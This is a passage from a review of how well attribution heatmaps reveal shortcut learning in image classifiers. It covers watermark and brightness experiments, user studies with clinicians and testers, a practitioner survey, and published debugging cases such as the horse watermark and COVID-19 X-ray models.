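With the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier was almost always right, even for unmarked pictures from other classes. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that a person could use. They did not report a user study of this, but a classifier could plausibly detect small differences across thousands of pixels that people overlook.

These results show that heatmaps contain information about a shortcut, but they don't give developers a way to find an unknown one. Training the classifier required 70 networks with the shortcut being tested, so developers would need to know the shortcut already. The classifier may also be detecting that a network was trained on altered pictures, which could leave traces even if the network doesn't rely on the alteration. A useful test would be to train a classifier on networks with squares and stripes and then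 try it on networks with noise. Success would suggest that shortcuts have a common signature, which developers could look for without knowing the particular shortcut.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, test for shortcuts that people can't readily see in the images. Neural networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally can't say which features reveal it. A network trained to detect Alzheimer's disease might use the same features if the disease is more common in one sex in its training data. Achara and colleagues divide every scan into regions and rank the regions by average attribution score for three networks: the one under investigation, one trained to predict sex, and one trained to detect the disease on data balanced by sex. If the ranking for the network under investigation is closer to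 the sex predictor's than the balanced network's ranking is, the network under investigation is probably using sex.

Their correlations increased with the association between sex and disease in the training data, and they could distinguish a shortcut in one region from one spread across the image. The developer has to suspect a shortcut related to sex and have labels for sex, but doesn't have to see the shortcut or know where it is. With those labels, comparing the network's error rates for men and women would be a simpler first check. The rankings also show where the shortcut is, and Achara and colleagues used that location to weaken its influence and reduce errors in the worst-affected group.

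### The same watermark in three training sets

In February 2026, Clark and colleagues published the most direct test of false alarms so far. They made three versions of a dataset of 9,600 cat and dog pictures. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the class. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of the dogs and half of the cats. The clean version had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version and tested them all on the same pictures, with and without the watermark.

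The measure of whether the networks had learned the shortcut was AUROC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen dog a higher score for "dog" than a randomly chosen cat. Networks trained on the confounded set scored 0.92 on similarly confounded test data, 0.79 when watermarks were equally common on cats and dogs, and 0.86 when there were no watermarks. These differences show that the networks relied on the watermark. Networks trained on the balanced set scored about 0.89 on all three kinds of test data.

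Faithful heatmaps should therefore give the watermark much more weight in the confounded networks than in the balanced ones. Clark and colleagues divided the average absolute score of a watermark pixel by the average for the whole picture, so a ratio of 2 means twice the average importance. The table shows the results for cats with a watermark, and those for dogs were similar.

| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | Clean training |
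|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge detector, no model | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

Deconvolution is a close relative of Guided Backpropagation, Gradient SHAP estimates SHAP scores from gradients, and the last two methods are versions of LRP. All five highlighted the watermark in every kind of network. The networks that had never seen a watermark gave it the most weight. The edge detector highlighted the watermark about as strongly as Integrated Gradients did for a network that relied on it. *XAI-TRIS*, an earlier benchmark by Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), also found that attributions can resemble the output of edge filters.

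Across all the heatmaps, the presence of a watermark explained 45% (Deconvolution) to 67% (LRP-ε) of the variation in its score. Whether the training was confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. With clean training included in the comparison, the training set explains 8% to 31%, mainly because the clean networks reacted so strongly. Clark and colleagues conclude that attribution depends mostly on salience, meaning how much a structure stands out in the picture, and that researchers should re-examine earlier success stories. One of these is the well-known case of a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses, where the analysts used the same LRP settings.

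The figure of 2% to 3% understates the effect of training for a developer who has a watermarked picture, because the variation it refers to includes the large gap between pictures with and without a watermark. The published averages and standard errors imply that the difference between confounded and balanced training explains roughly 10% to 20% of the variation among watermarked pictures alone. For Integrated Gradients, the best cut-off on the watermark's score would correctly identify which training a network had from one heatmap about 64% of the time. So the heatmap does contain some information about the shortcut, as Cardozo and colleagues say. But few people could tell a score of 1.89 from one of 1.72 by eye, and a developer with only one network has no other score to compare it with.

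The results also bear on whether a heatmap can reveal a shortcut in images that lack the feature it relies on. On cat images without a watermark, Integrated Gradients scored the area where the watermark would have appeared at 1.11 for confounded networks, 1.03 for balanced networks and 1.17 for clean ones. The confounded networks' output should have depended on that area, just as the white-square network's output apparently depended on the square's usual location, but the area scored slightly higher for the clean networks. The two studies may differ because of the method, since Grad-CAM scores coarse regions, or because the watermark was a weaker clue than a square on every car.

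### Brightness and the baseline

A watermark stands out because it has sharp edges and makes the picture brighter. To separate these effects, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted colour encoding, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest. The pictures contained the same information and the networks performed equally well. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the score of the watermarked area, even for networks that relied on the watermark. The same happened with Integrated Gradients for confounded and balanced networks. With Deconvolution and LRP-αβ, the watermark still raised the score.

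A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose the watermark brightens a pixel from 0.5 to 0.9, and the pixel has weight w. With a baseline of zero, the pixel's score rises from 0.5w to 0.9w. After inversion, the watermark changes the pixel from 0.5 to 0.1 and an equivalent model gives it weight −w, so the score's magnitude falls from 0.5w to 0.1w. The two models respond identically to the watermark, but the scores differ because zero means black in one encoding and white in the other. Sarpong and Commey describe the general fault of a zero baseline as confusing "important to the model" with "not equal to zero".

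"Salience" is a slightly misleading name for the main effect, because the watermark is equally conspicuous to a person in both encodings, yet its effect on the score mostly reversed for three of the five methods. Clark and colleagues infer that a pixel's numerical value matters more than edges overall. This explanation is less discouraging than one based on visual salience, because a user can change the baseline. A baseline of average grey would give weight to both dark and bright structures, but it would hide any of that same grey.

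In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole pictures. They used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, with hue, lightness and saturation as separate inputs, and made a confounded version by darkening half of the animals and brightening half of the vehicles. Networks trained on this version scored 0.97 on similar data but only 0.64 when lightness was unrelated to the class. Every method except Deconvolution gave the lightness channel more attribution in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, whether or not the network was trained on confounded data. But darkness was as good a clue as brightness for the confounded networks, so a developer who examined dark pictures of animals would probably have missed a very strong shortcut. Deconvolution did better, giving lightness more weight in both dark and bright pictures, and only for the confounded networks.

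### How much of the highlighting is false?

For someone debugging a model, a highlighted watermark is a false alarm only if the model doesn't respond to it. The clean networks did respond, since their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the pictures had watermarks, and to 0.85 when most of the dogs and few of the cats had them. The watermark may have hidden part of the animal, or its unfamiliar edges may have interfered with classification. Either way, those pixels changed the outputs, and a faithful heatmap should show this. The high scores for clean networks are therefore weak evidence against attribution. Clark and colleagues mainly ask whether attribution identifies informative features, not whether it is faithful.

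The balanced networks are a better test because the watermark hardly affected their performance. Its pixels still received about 1.7 times the average attribution. However, a faithful method may also highlight these pixels, because a network can learn to use the watermark as a suppressor, subtracting it from the picture. This would involve the watermark's pixels but leave the prediction nearly unchanged.

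Taking absolute values hides this difference. Two watermark pixels that score +3 and −3 have no net effect on the output, but their absolute scores add up to 6, the same as for two pixels that both score +3. Adding the signed scores over the watermark might therefore separate balanced networks from confounded ones much better. Absolute values are still reasonable for studying what users see, since many heatmaps show only the size of the scores.

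Clark and colleagues could settle much of this with data they already have. They have every test picture with and without the watermark, so they could measure how much removing the watermark changes each network's output, and compare that change with the sum of the signed scores in the watermarked area. A close match would show that the methods measure the model's sensitivity and that the mistake is treating sensitivity as reliance on a shortcut. If the two differ substantially, that would support their stronger claim that attributions largely reflect the picture instead of the model.

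The choice of methods and networks also limits the result. All the watermark networks had the same fairly small convolutional design, and the methods used default settings. The study did not include occlusion, which did best in the tests with hidden triggers. As of December 2026, the study appears to have no published reply.

Two later papers suggest better ways to run such tests. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), which examines heatmaps for networks that distinguish photographs from AI-generated pictures, argues that a heatmap should have to beat the best trivial control, such as an edge detector, and not just a random map. Most heatmaps passed for the network finally selected, but the results varied between networks, so the general result for one small design may not hold for others. *Hide and Seek* (2026) varies the share of training pictures that contain a coloured block and checks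 whether attribution to real concepts declines as the network relies more on the block. This is more informative than comparing two extremes, but the paper calculates its correlations across only four shares, and with four points a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

### Searching without a suspect

A few false alarms do little harm. If a heatmap highlights five structures and one is a real shortcut, the developer can find it by intervening on each one. But a heatmap that only highlights whatever is bright or sharp-edged saves no work, because the developer could have listed those structures by looking at the images. To be useful, attribution has to rank the real shortcut above other conspicuous structures, and the results for balanced networks suggest that common methods often fail to do this.

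Looking for patterns across many heatmaps might work better than inspecting them one by one. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) groups similar heatmaps, so pictures in which the network relies on something unusual may form a separate cluster. Nobody has to suspect a particular shortcut beforehand, but a person still has to work out what each cluster means. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, tested SpRAy with little data and very strong shortcuts, conditions they consider realistic for medicine. It performed poorly when the features were complex or when very few pictures broke the link between shortcut and class. This is a serious limitation because the strongest shortcuts leave the fewest exceptions. If nearly every picture in a class has a tag, there may be too few untagged pictures to form their own cluster.

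Another approach is to look for individual inputs with unusual attributions. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) studies models that take a picture and a text, and measures how much each contributes to a prediction. In a test with handwritten digits, a marker planted in the picture raised the picture's average share from 39.6% to 74.9%. The method compared each input with a reference population and flagged every case with a shortcut in the picture and 73.8% of those with one in the text, with no false alarms.

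The test used pools of only 10 or 15 inputs per group. With no false alarms among 15 inputs, the true rate could still be as high as 18%. These inputs also had no shortcut, so the result doesn't show what happens when the marker is present but the model ignores it. The method also depends on the shortcut being unusual, because a high share for the picture will look normal if the reference population already contains many marked pictures.

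For text, *UNMASK* (2026) screens candidate shortcuts without attribution scores. It uses real examples that contain a feature but whose correct label contradicts the one the feature suggests. Suppose a classifier of film reviews associates a director's name with praise. Among negative reviews, it might wrongly predict "positive" for 30% of those that mention the name and 10% of those that don't. If the difference is significant, a second stage tests the feature on altered texts, because negative reviews that mention the director may be milder than the others. The screening takes little compute and uses the model's actual errors, but it can only test features on its list, and it needs enough examples that break the pattern.

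Some shortcuts would escape all these methods because they have no particular place in the input. The detector in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* learned a shortcut even though its training and test pictures were kept properly separate. All the real photographs had passed through one service's image processing, and all the artificial ones had come through a generator's own software, so the detector could tell them apart by the traces of processing. When its developers removed one such trace, the detector switched to another. A heatmap of these pictures can show where the detector found the traces, but the highlighted areas contain nothing that a person would recognise as a fault.

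## Experiments with users and a survey of practitioners

A heatmap's accuracy doesn't establish whether it helps people, because they may misread an accurate heatmap or find the right place with an inaccurate one. To find out whether attribution improves people's judgement, researchers have to give attributions to some people, withhold them from others and compare the results. They have measured how well people predict what a model will do, notice that a model is faulty, and make decisions with a model's help. People can improve on one of these measures without improving on the others. For example, a doctor who copies every answer of a good model may make better decisions than before but will never catch the model's errors.

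### Predicting a model's output

Simulatability is how well someone can predict a model's outputs with the help of its explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and its explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input with its output and explanation, and predicts what the model will do when the input changes. Counterfactual simulation is closer to what a developer or a rejected loan applicant wants to know, but it requires the kind of inference that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows to be unreliable in the worst case.

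The few results on attribution are not encouraging. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues in which LRP heatmaps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but gave them little help in predicting its output on new images. For language models, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that a model's own written reasoning helps with counterfactual simulation much more than attributions put into words do. The same paper warns that some of these tests use language models in place of people, and that these models can bypass the explanations. If a model can guess the answer from the input alone, the test is weak evidence of what a person would learn from the scores.

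### Noticing that a model is faulty

In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. Participants looked at photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's prediction and a heatmap for each. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. Some models were sound, and each of the others had one of the four faults that the researchers also used to test the heatmaps themselves.

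The median rating for a sound model was 4 with gradient or SmoothGrad heatmaps and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For a model trained on wrong labels, the median was 2 with SmoothGrad and 1 with the other two methods. Participants also rejected a model whose top layer had lost its weights, and they did not recommend one that had to classify unfamiliar breeds. But the reasons they gave were overwhelmingly about the predictions. Someone who can see that a model has labelled a beagle "pug" has little need for a heatmap to reject it. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely less on the predictions in a task where they can't judge the answers themselves.

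The heatmaps seem to have mattered more for the fourth fault, a background shortcut. The median rating was 2 with the gradient, 2 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients, the last being the same as for the sound model. Most participants said that the heatmap had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, but some of them still recommended the model. All the participants saw heatmaps, so there is no way to tell how they would have rated the models from the predictions alone.

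The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues added that comparison. It had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The researchers told only a randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts. Participants rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale, with predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence functions. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as a hospital tag, that the user defines with example images. Influence functions rank training images by their effect on a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

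| What participants saw | Uninformed, clean model | Uninformed, shortcut model | Informed, clean model | Informed, shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among uninformed participants, SmoothGrad lowered the shortcut model's median from 4 to 3, a statistically significant drop. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so the heatmaps made people doubt the model without leading them to reject it. SmoothGrad users who knew about possible shortcuts also had a median of 3, and for them the difference from predictions alone was no longer significant. Only informed users of TCAV rejected the shortcut model. This makes sense, because TCAV scores each concept separately, so someone who already suspects a tag can look up its score.

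A low rating for a faulty model is useful only if a sound model gets a higher one. Influence functions also lowered uninformed participants' rating of the shortcut model to 3, but they did the same for the clean model, so participants became more sceptical without getting better at telling the two apart. SmoothGrad users rated the clean model one point higher than the shortcut model in both groups, the same gap as for TCAV. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the shortcut is unknown. That seems slightly too harsh on SmoothGrad, since a tester who doubts a model might investigate it further. However, a one-point difference between medians on a five-point scale is a coarse measure, and the study did not test whether doubtful participants would go on to find the shortcut.

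Adebayo and colleagues cite a large user study in which Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found that attribution heatmaps were no more effective than a simpler aid, showing people the most similar training images.

### Making decisions with a model's help

The best positive evidence comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), which reports two randomised experiments with people whose jobs involved similar tasks. In one, 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, with about ten seconds for each. In the other, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed lesions. Everyone saw an AI system's score for each image, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap.

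| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a person's accuracy on faulty and faultless images. Heatmaps raised it by 7.7 percentage points for the workers (95% interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 for the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3), and neither group took longer. The AI system alone scored 95.6% on the circuit boards and 82.2% on the X-rays. People with heatmaps did slightly better than the system, while people who saw only its score did worse.

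Senoner and colleagues had expected heatmaps to help people follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. Only the workers did both. The radiologists followed more of the AI's correct predictions, so they reported fewer lesions that weren't there, though they found no more real ones. They also overruled fewer of the AI's wrong predictions. Judging by its accuracy, the AI was wrong on only five images in each experiment, so there is little evidence on overruling in either. With heatmaps, a typical radiologist answered correctly on about 4.4 more of the 45 images that the AI got right, and on about 0.3 fewer of the other five. The radiologists' decisions clearly improved because they agreed more often with a good model, not because they caught more of its errors.

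The workers may also have benefited just from knowing where to look. Their heatmaps marked the places where a board seemed to differ from a faultless one, which helps when there are only ten seconds to find a missing component. A heatmap that covers the defect can help in this way even if it doesn't accurately show how the AI computed its score.

The size of the benefit also depends on expertise. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports an experiment with 117 physicians from internal and emergency medicine and 106 radiologists. Explanations made the physicians more accurate but not the radiologists, who were already right on most cases and had little room to improve. The analysis covered only six patient cases.

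The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in the medical journal JAMA. In the trial, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, their accuracy was 73%. Predictions from an ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when shown with a heatmap of the chest X-ray. To test the effect of systematic errors, the researchers also trained biased models, including one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. Predictions from biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference between those two figures is not statistically significant, and its 95% interval runs from heatmaps lowering accuracy by 2.7 points to raising it by 7.2.

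The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, such as bones whose low density reveals the patient's age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that the team considered these heatmaps obvious and had expected clinicians to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly. A more faithful attribution method would not have solved this problem, since the heatmaps already highlighted evidence of the fault. The clinicians had to work out that highlighted bones meant the model was using age, and then disregard a prediction they had just read. The participants were clinicians answering an online survey, so the trial provides little evidence about model developers, who might find this easier because they know what a shortcut is.

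Several recent medical studies report gains without isolating what the explanations contributed. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists read 912 images, first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. But they had already read every image once, so memory or practice could explain much of the improvement. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) compares using an AI system that explains its predictions to using no AI. Eight clinicians' accuracy rose by 10%, but with so few people this could easily be chance (p = 0.62). Even a clear gain would not have shown whether the predictions or the explanations were responsible.

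### What practitioners say

People who use explanation methods in their work are more positive about them than most of these experiments would suggest. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Of these, 24 (70.6%) had used feature attribution, and between them they named 16 methods. Debugging or improving a model was a goal for 18 (52.9%). When asked about difficulties, 15 (44.1%) said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, yet 26 (76.5%) said explanations had helped at least moderately. At least seven people must have given both answers, since 15 and 26 add up to seven more than 34.

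Respondents' checks on the explanations were often weak. The most common check, which 15 respondents used, was to compare the explanations with expert knowledge. This tests whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful. Twelve used a quantitative metric and four ran a user study. Eight either did not evaluate correctness or assumed it because the explanations matched their expectations. Ease of use and popularity were also more common reasons for choosing a method than rigorous research behind it.

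The survey had only 34 respondents, so the percentages are rough. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the true share of users who don't know how to check an explanation could be anywhere from about 29% to 61%, and the share who find explanations at least moderately helpful could be from about 60% to 88%. The sample was not random, though. About 70% of respondents worked in academia and only six in industry, and Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people who had found explanations useful may have been more inclined to take part. The question about helpfulness also covered every kind of explanation, not just attribution. The survey is good evidence that experienced users run into these problems, but it can't show how common the problems are among, say, developers of credit models.

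It also doesn't show that the projects went better because of the explanations, since nobody knows how they would have gone without them. Machine learning researchers seldom run the experiments that could settle this. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences. By its classification, 77% proposed a new method and 56% reported tests of faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study. The model's answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of a sample of 25. The count excludes conferences on human–computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

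### Felt and measured benefit

Experiments show that people's opinions of explanations can differ from how they act on them. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and a blood-pressure drug for 16 patient cases each. In some cases the doctors saw a dose suggested by an AI system, and in others they also saw which features had mattered most to the system. Compared with no suggestion, the AI's dose alone shifted their fluid prescriptions by 90 ml per hour on average, and the dose with feature scores shifted them by 85 ml, so the scores added no measurable influence. The doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness also did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice.

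Nagendran and colleagues infer that self-reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations. This is reasonable, but doctors can benefit from an explanation without following the advice. They might value the feature scores because the scores help them spot a bad suggestion. The cases had no agreed correct dose, so the experiment could not measure whether the prescriptions improved.

People can also be affected by an explanation without noticing. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) had 220 physicians read chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. The explanations were either local, based on features of the X-ray at hand, or global, based on typical examples. Radiologists were more accurate with local explanations, according to the summary of the results in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025). But Prinster and colleagues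 found no evidence that the type of explanation changed how confident the physicians felt or how useful they found the AI. The physicians also trusted local explanations more whether or not the advice was correct, which is a risk if the model is faulty.

A survey in which users say that explanations increase their trust is weak evidence of a benefit. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (2026), 11 of 12 cardiologists said that reports based on SHAP increased their trust, but the study did not test whether they could tell right predictions from wrong ones. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) included false diagnoses in a survey of 33 physicians. Although 88% of the physicians agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis, half trusted the false diagnoses across the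 explanation methods tested.

Researchers can test whether people use the content of an explanation by giving them a false one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes such a control. Clinicians chose insulin doses by themselves, then with an AI system's suggested dose, and then with an explanation as well. In ten cases, without telling the clinicians, the researchers had shuffled the explanation so that its scores were attached to the wrong features. If shuffled scores change decisions and confidence as much as real ones, people are reacting to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. Nagendran and colleagues cite an earlier experiment outside medicine in which people moved further towards the AI's advice when it came with an explanation, but good explanations moved them no further than poor ones.

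## Documented cases of debugging real models

Experiments with planted faults and volunteer testers can't show whether attribution has helped anyone find a fault in a real model, but several published cases suggest that it has. Each case needs an intervention to confirm it, because Clark and colleagues found that common methods highlight a conspicuous watermark even in networks that hardly use it. If an easier check would have found the same fault, the case is only weak evidence that attribution is useful.

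### Wolves, huskies and newsgroups

In the best-known case, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a fault into a classifier to see whether people would notice it. In the paper that introduced LIME, they trained the classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, which they chose so that all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

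The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions, eight of them right. The two mistakes were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. After seeing only the predictions, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations of the same predictions, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. That is a large change, but there was no comparison group, and some students might have spotted the snow on a second look anyway, since nearly half had already done so without the explanations.

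The same paper describes a real fault that gets much less attention. A standard collection of newsgroup posts includes headers and author names that reveal which group a post came from. A classifier trained on it to separate posts on atheism from posts on Christianity was right on 94.0% of test posts, but on only 57.3% of pages from websites on the two subjects. When Ribeiro and colleagues removed many of the misleading words by hand and retrained it, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the posts and rose to 69.0% on the websites. Anyone choosing between the two classifiers by their accuracy on the test posts would have picked the one that did worse on the websites. People recruited online without machine learning expertise usually picked the better one after comparing explanations of both. Other recruits deleted words that looked irrelevant to them. After three rounds of deletion, each taking under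 four minutes, the resulting classifiers did much better on the websites.

Ribeiro and colleagues already knew about the fault, but other people had missed it. They cite an experiment in which participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on this dataset without noticing the problem, and they say that many researchers had unknowingly published classifiers with the same weakness. Testing on websites shows that the classifier fails, and the explanations show why. For text, an even easier way to find the reason is probably to train a linear model on the same words and look at its largest weights.

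### The photographer's watermark

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patches and passes them to a linear model. Nobody seems to have suspected a fault, but for some horse pictures, LRP heatmaps of the older classifier concentrated on the lower left corner, which contained a photographer's tag. Inspecting the data then showed similar tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), an earlier comparison of the same two designs, had already mentioned copyright text as a misleading feature.

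Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. Without the tag, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, its answer changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag made almost no difference to the deep network, whose heatmap highlighted the horse and rider. The two models' heatmaps therefore differed in the same way as their behaviour. This only partly answers the worry that LRP highlights any watermark, because the two models needed different versions of LRP.

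*How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) is less careful. It trains another deep network on the same benchmark, finds the watermark highlighted again, and takes this as confirmation that the network relies on it. Lapuschkin and colleagues' own deep network ignored the watermark, so the highlighting can't establish whether a different network relies on it.

Someone could have found the tags by scrolling through the horse pictures, but apparently nobody did for almost a decade. The published scores also gave developers a good reason to open those pictures. The older classifier was only one point behind the deep network on horses, compared with 13 to 35 points on each of the other five animals. These scores are in average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures of a class above all the others. The tag may not fully explain the small gap on horses, because many of the horse pictures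 came from riding shows and the classifier also used the hurdles.

A second fault reported in the same paper is better evidence that attribution can find faults that nobody is looking for. The deep network needed square inputs, so the software padded other pictures by repeating their border pixels. Lapuschkin and colleagues had examined heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing a problem with the padding. SpRAy, the clustering method that later did poorly in Delzer and Bender's tests, then separated out a group of aeroplane pictures that the network recognised partly by their padding, which was mostly plain blue sky. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. That experiment takes minutes, but only someone who already suspected the padding would try it.

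Their third example did not really need attribution. A network scored highly at a pinball video game by nudging the table, and the heatmaps showed that it ignored the flippers. Counting how often it pressed each button would have revealed the same thing.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In 2020, researchers announced many models that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, doubted these models before seeing any heatmap, because the training sets took their COVID-19 cases from one source and their other cases from another. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. Researchers tended to publish instructions instead of trained models, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not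 suitable*, so the team trained its own versions. The positive cases came from a collection of 408 X-rays, most cropped from scientific publications, and the negative cases came from 112,120 X-rays taken at one American hospital.

When DeGrave and colleagues tested the models on X-rays from hospitals in Spain, predictive performance fell by half. They checked some other explanations, such as overly complex networks and differences in how the sources defined a positive case, but the gap remained.

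The researchers next applied Expected Gradients, an attribution method that averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, but many also highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, arrows, the image edges or the diaphragm. The researchers also trained an image generator to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the opacity of the lungs, as the disease does, but also the side markers and image borders. The detectors reliably assigned the altered images to the class they were made to resemble.

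Finally, they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative X-ray, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Their p-values imply that only four of these swaps raised the negative X-ray's score more than the marker swap did, and that none lowered the positive X-ray's score more. Few other case reports include such a control, and without one it is hard to know whether any edit of that size would have had a similar effect.

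Simpler checks would have found most of this. Knowing where the data came from was enough to raise suspicion, the test in other hospitals showed that something was wrong, and averaging the X-rays from each source made the differences in markers and borders visible. Attribution helped to show which of these differences the models used. That is useful because a test on outside data can miss a shortcut that also works there. Patients' positioning differed between positive and negative X-rays in Spain as well as in the original data, so shortcuts probably also explain part of the performance that remained on the outside data.

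Heatmaps do little to reveal shortcuts that affect the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one kind of shortcut, and finds that sharpness and contrast differ between positive and negative X-rays in a popular public COVID-19 dataset. A small sample of heatmaps can also mislead. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the team worked, that a system may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, with problems becoming clear only over many.

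### More recent cases

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, report what may be the strongest case for attribution. One of their models looks for manufacturing defects by measuring how much a photograph differs from photographs of faultless products. They wanted to know how it worked because the method is crude, yet it achieved a surprisingly high F1 score of 0.92 on a standard benchmark (F1 combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct).

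The heatmaps mostly highlighted the defects, but part of the score fell on irrelevant background. Kauffmann and colleagues then rewrote each image as a sum of coarse and fine patterns and calculated attributions for those patterns. The background's share came mostly from the finest ones, which depend on how software shrinks a photograph. When they switched to a better resizing method that smooths out such detail, F1 fell to 0.80 and the share of defects missed rose from 4% to 26%. A developer could have tried another resizing method without attribution, but would have had little reason to expect better image quality to do harm.

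They also examined CLIP, a widely used network that turns images into lists of numbers for other models to use. Attribution indicated that CLIP represented two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a logo in the corner. Adding the logo to every picture in a truck classification task lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%. Earlier work had reported that other models relied on this logo, so the finding was only partly new.

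No published case from 2025 or 2026 seems to meet the strictest standard, in which attribution exposes a fault that nobody had planted or suspected. The closest is probably *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025). Before training a network on brain scans, researchers often use software to remove everything except the brain. Tinauer and colleagues suspected from the start that this step, called skull-stripping, adds misleading cues. They trained networks on 990 scans from Alzheimer's patients and 990 from healthy people. Average accuracy was 71.1% on whole-head scans and 81.6% on skull-stripped scans. LRP heatmaps of the networks trained on skull-stripped scans highlighted the brain's outline.

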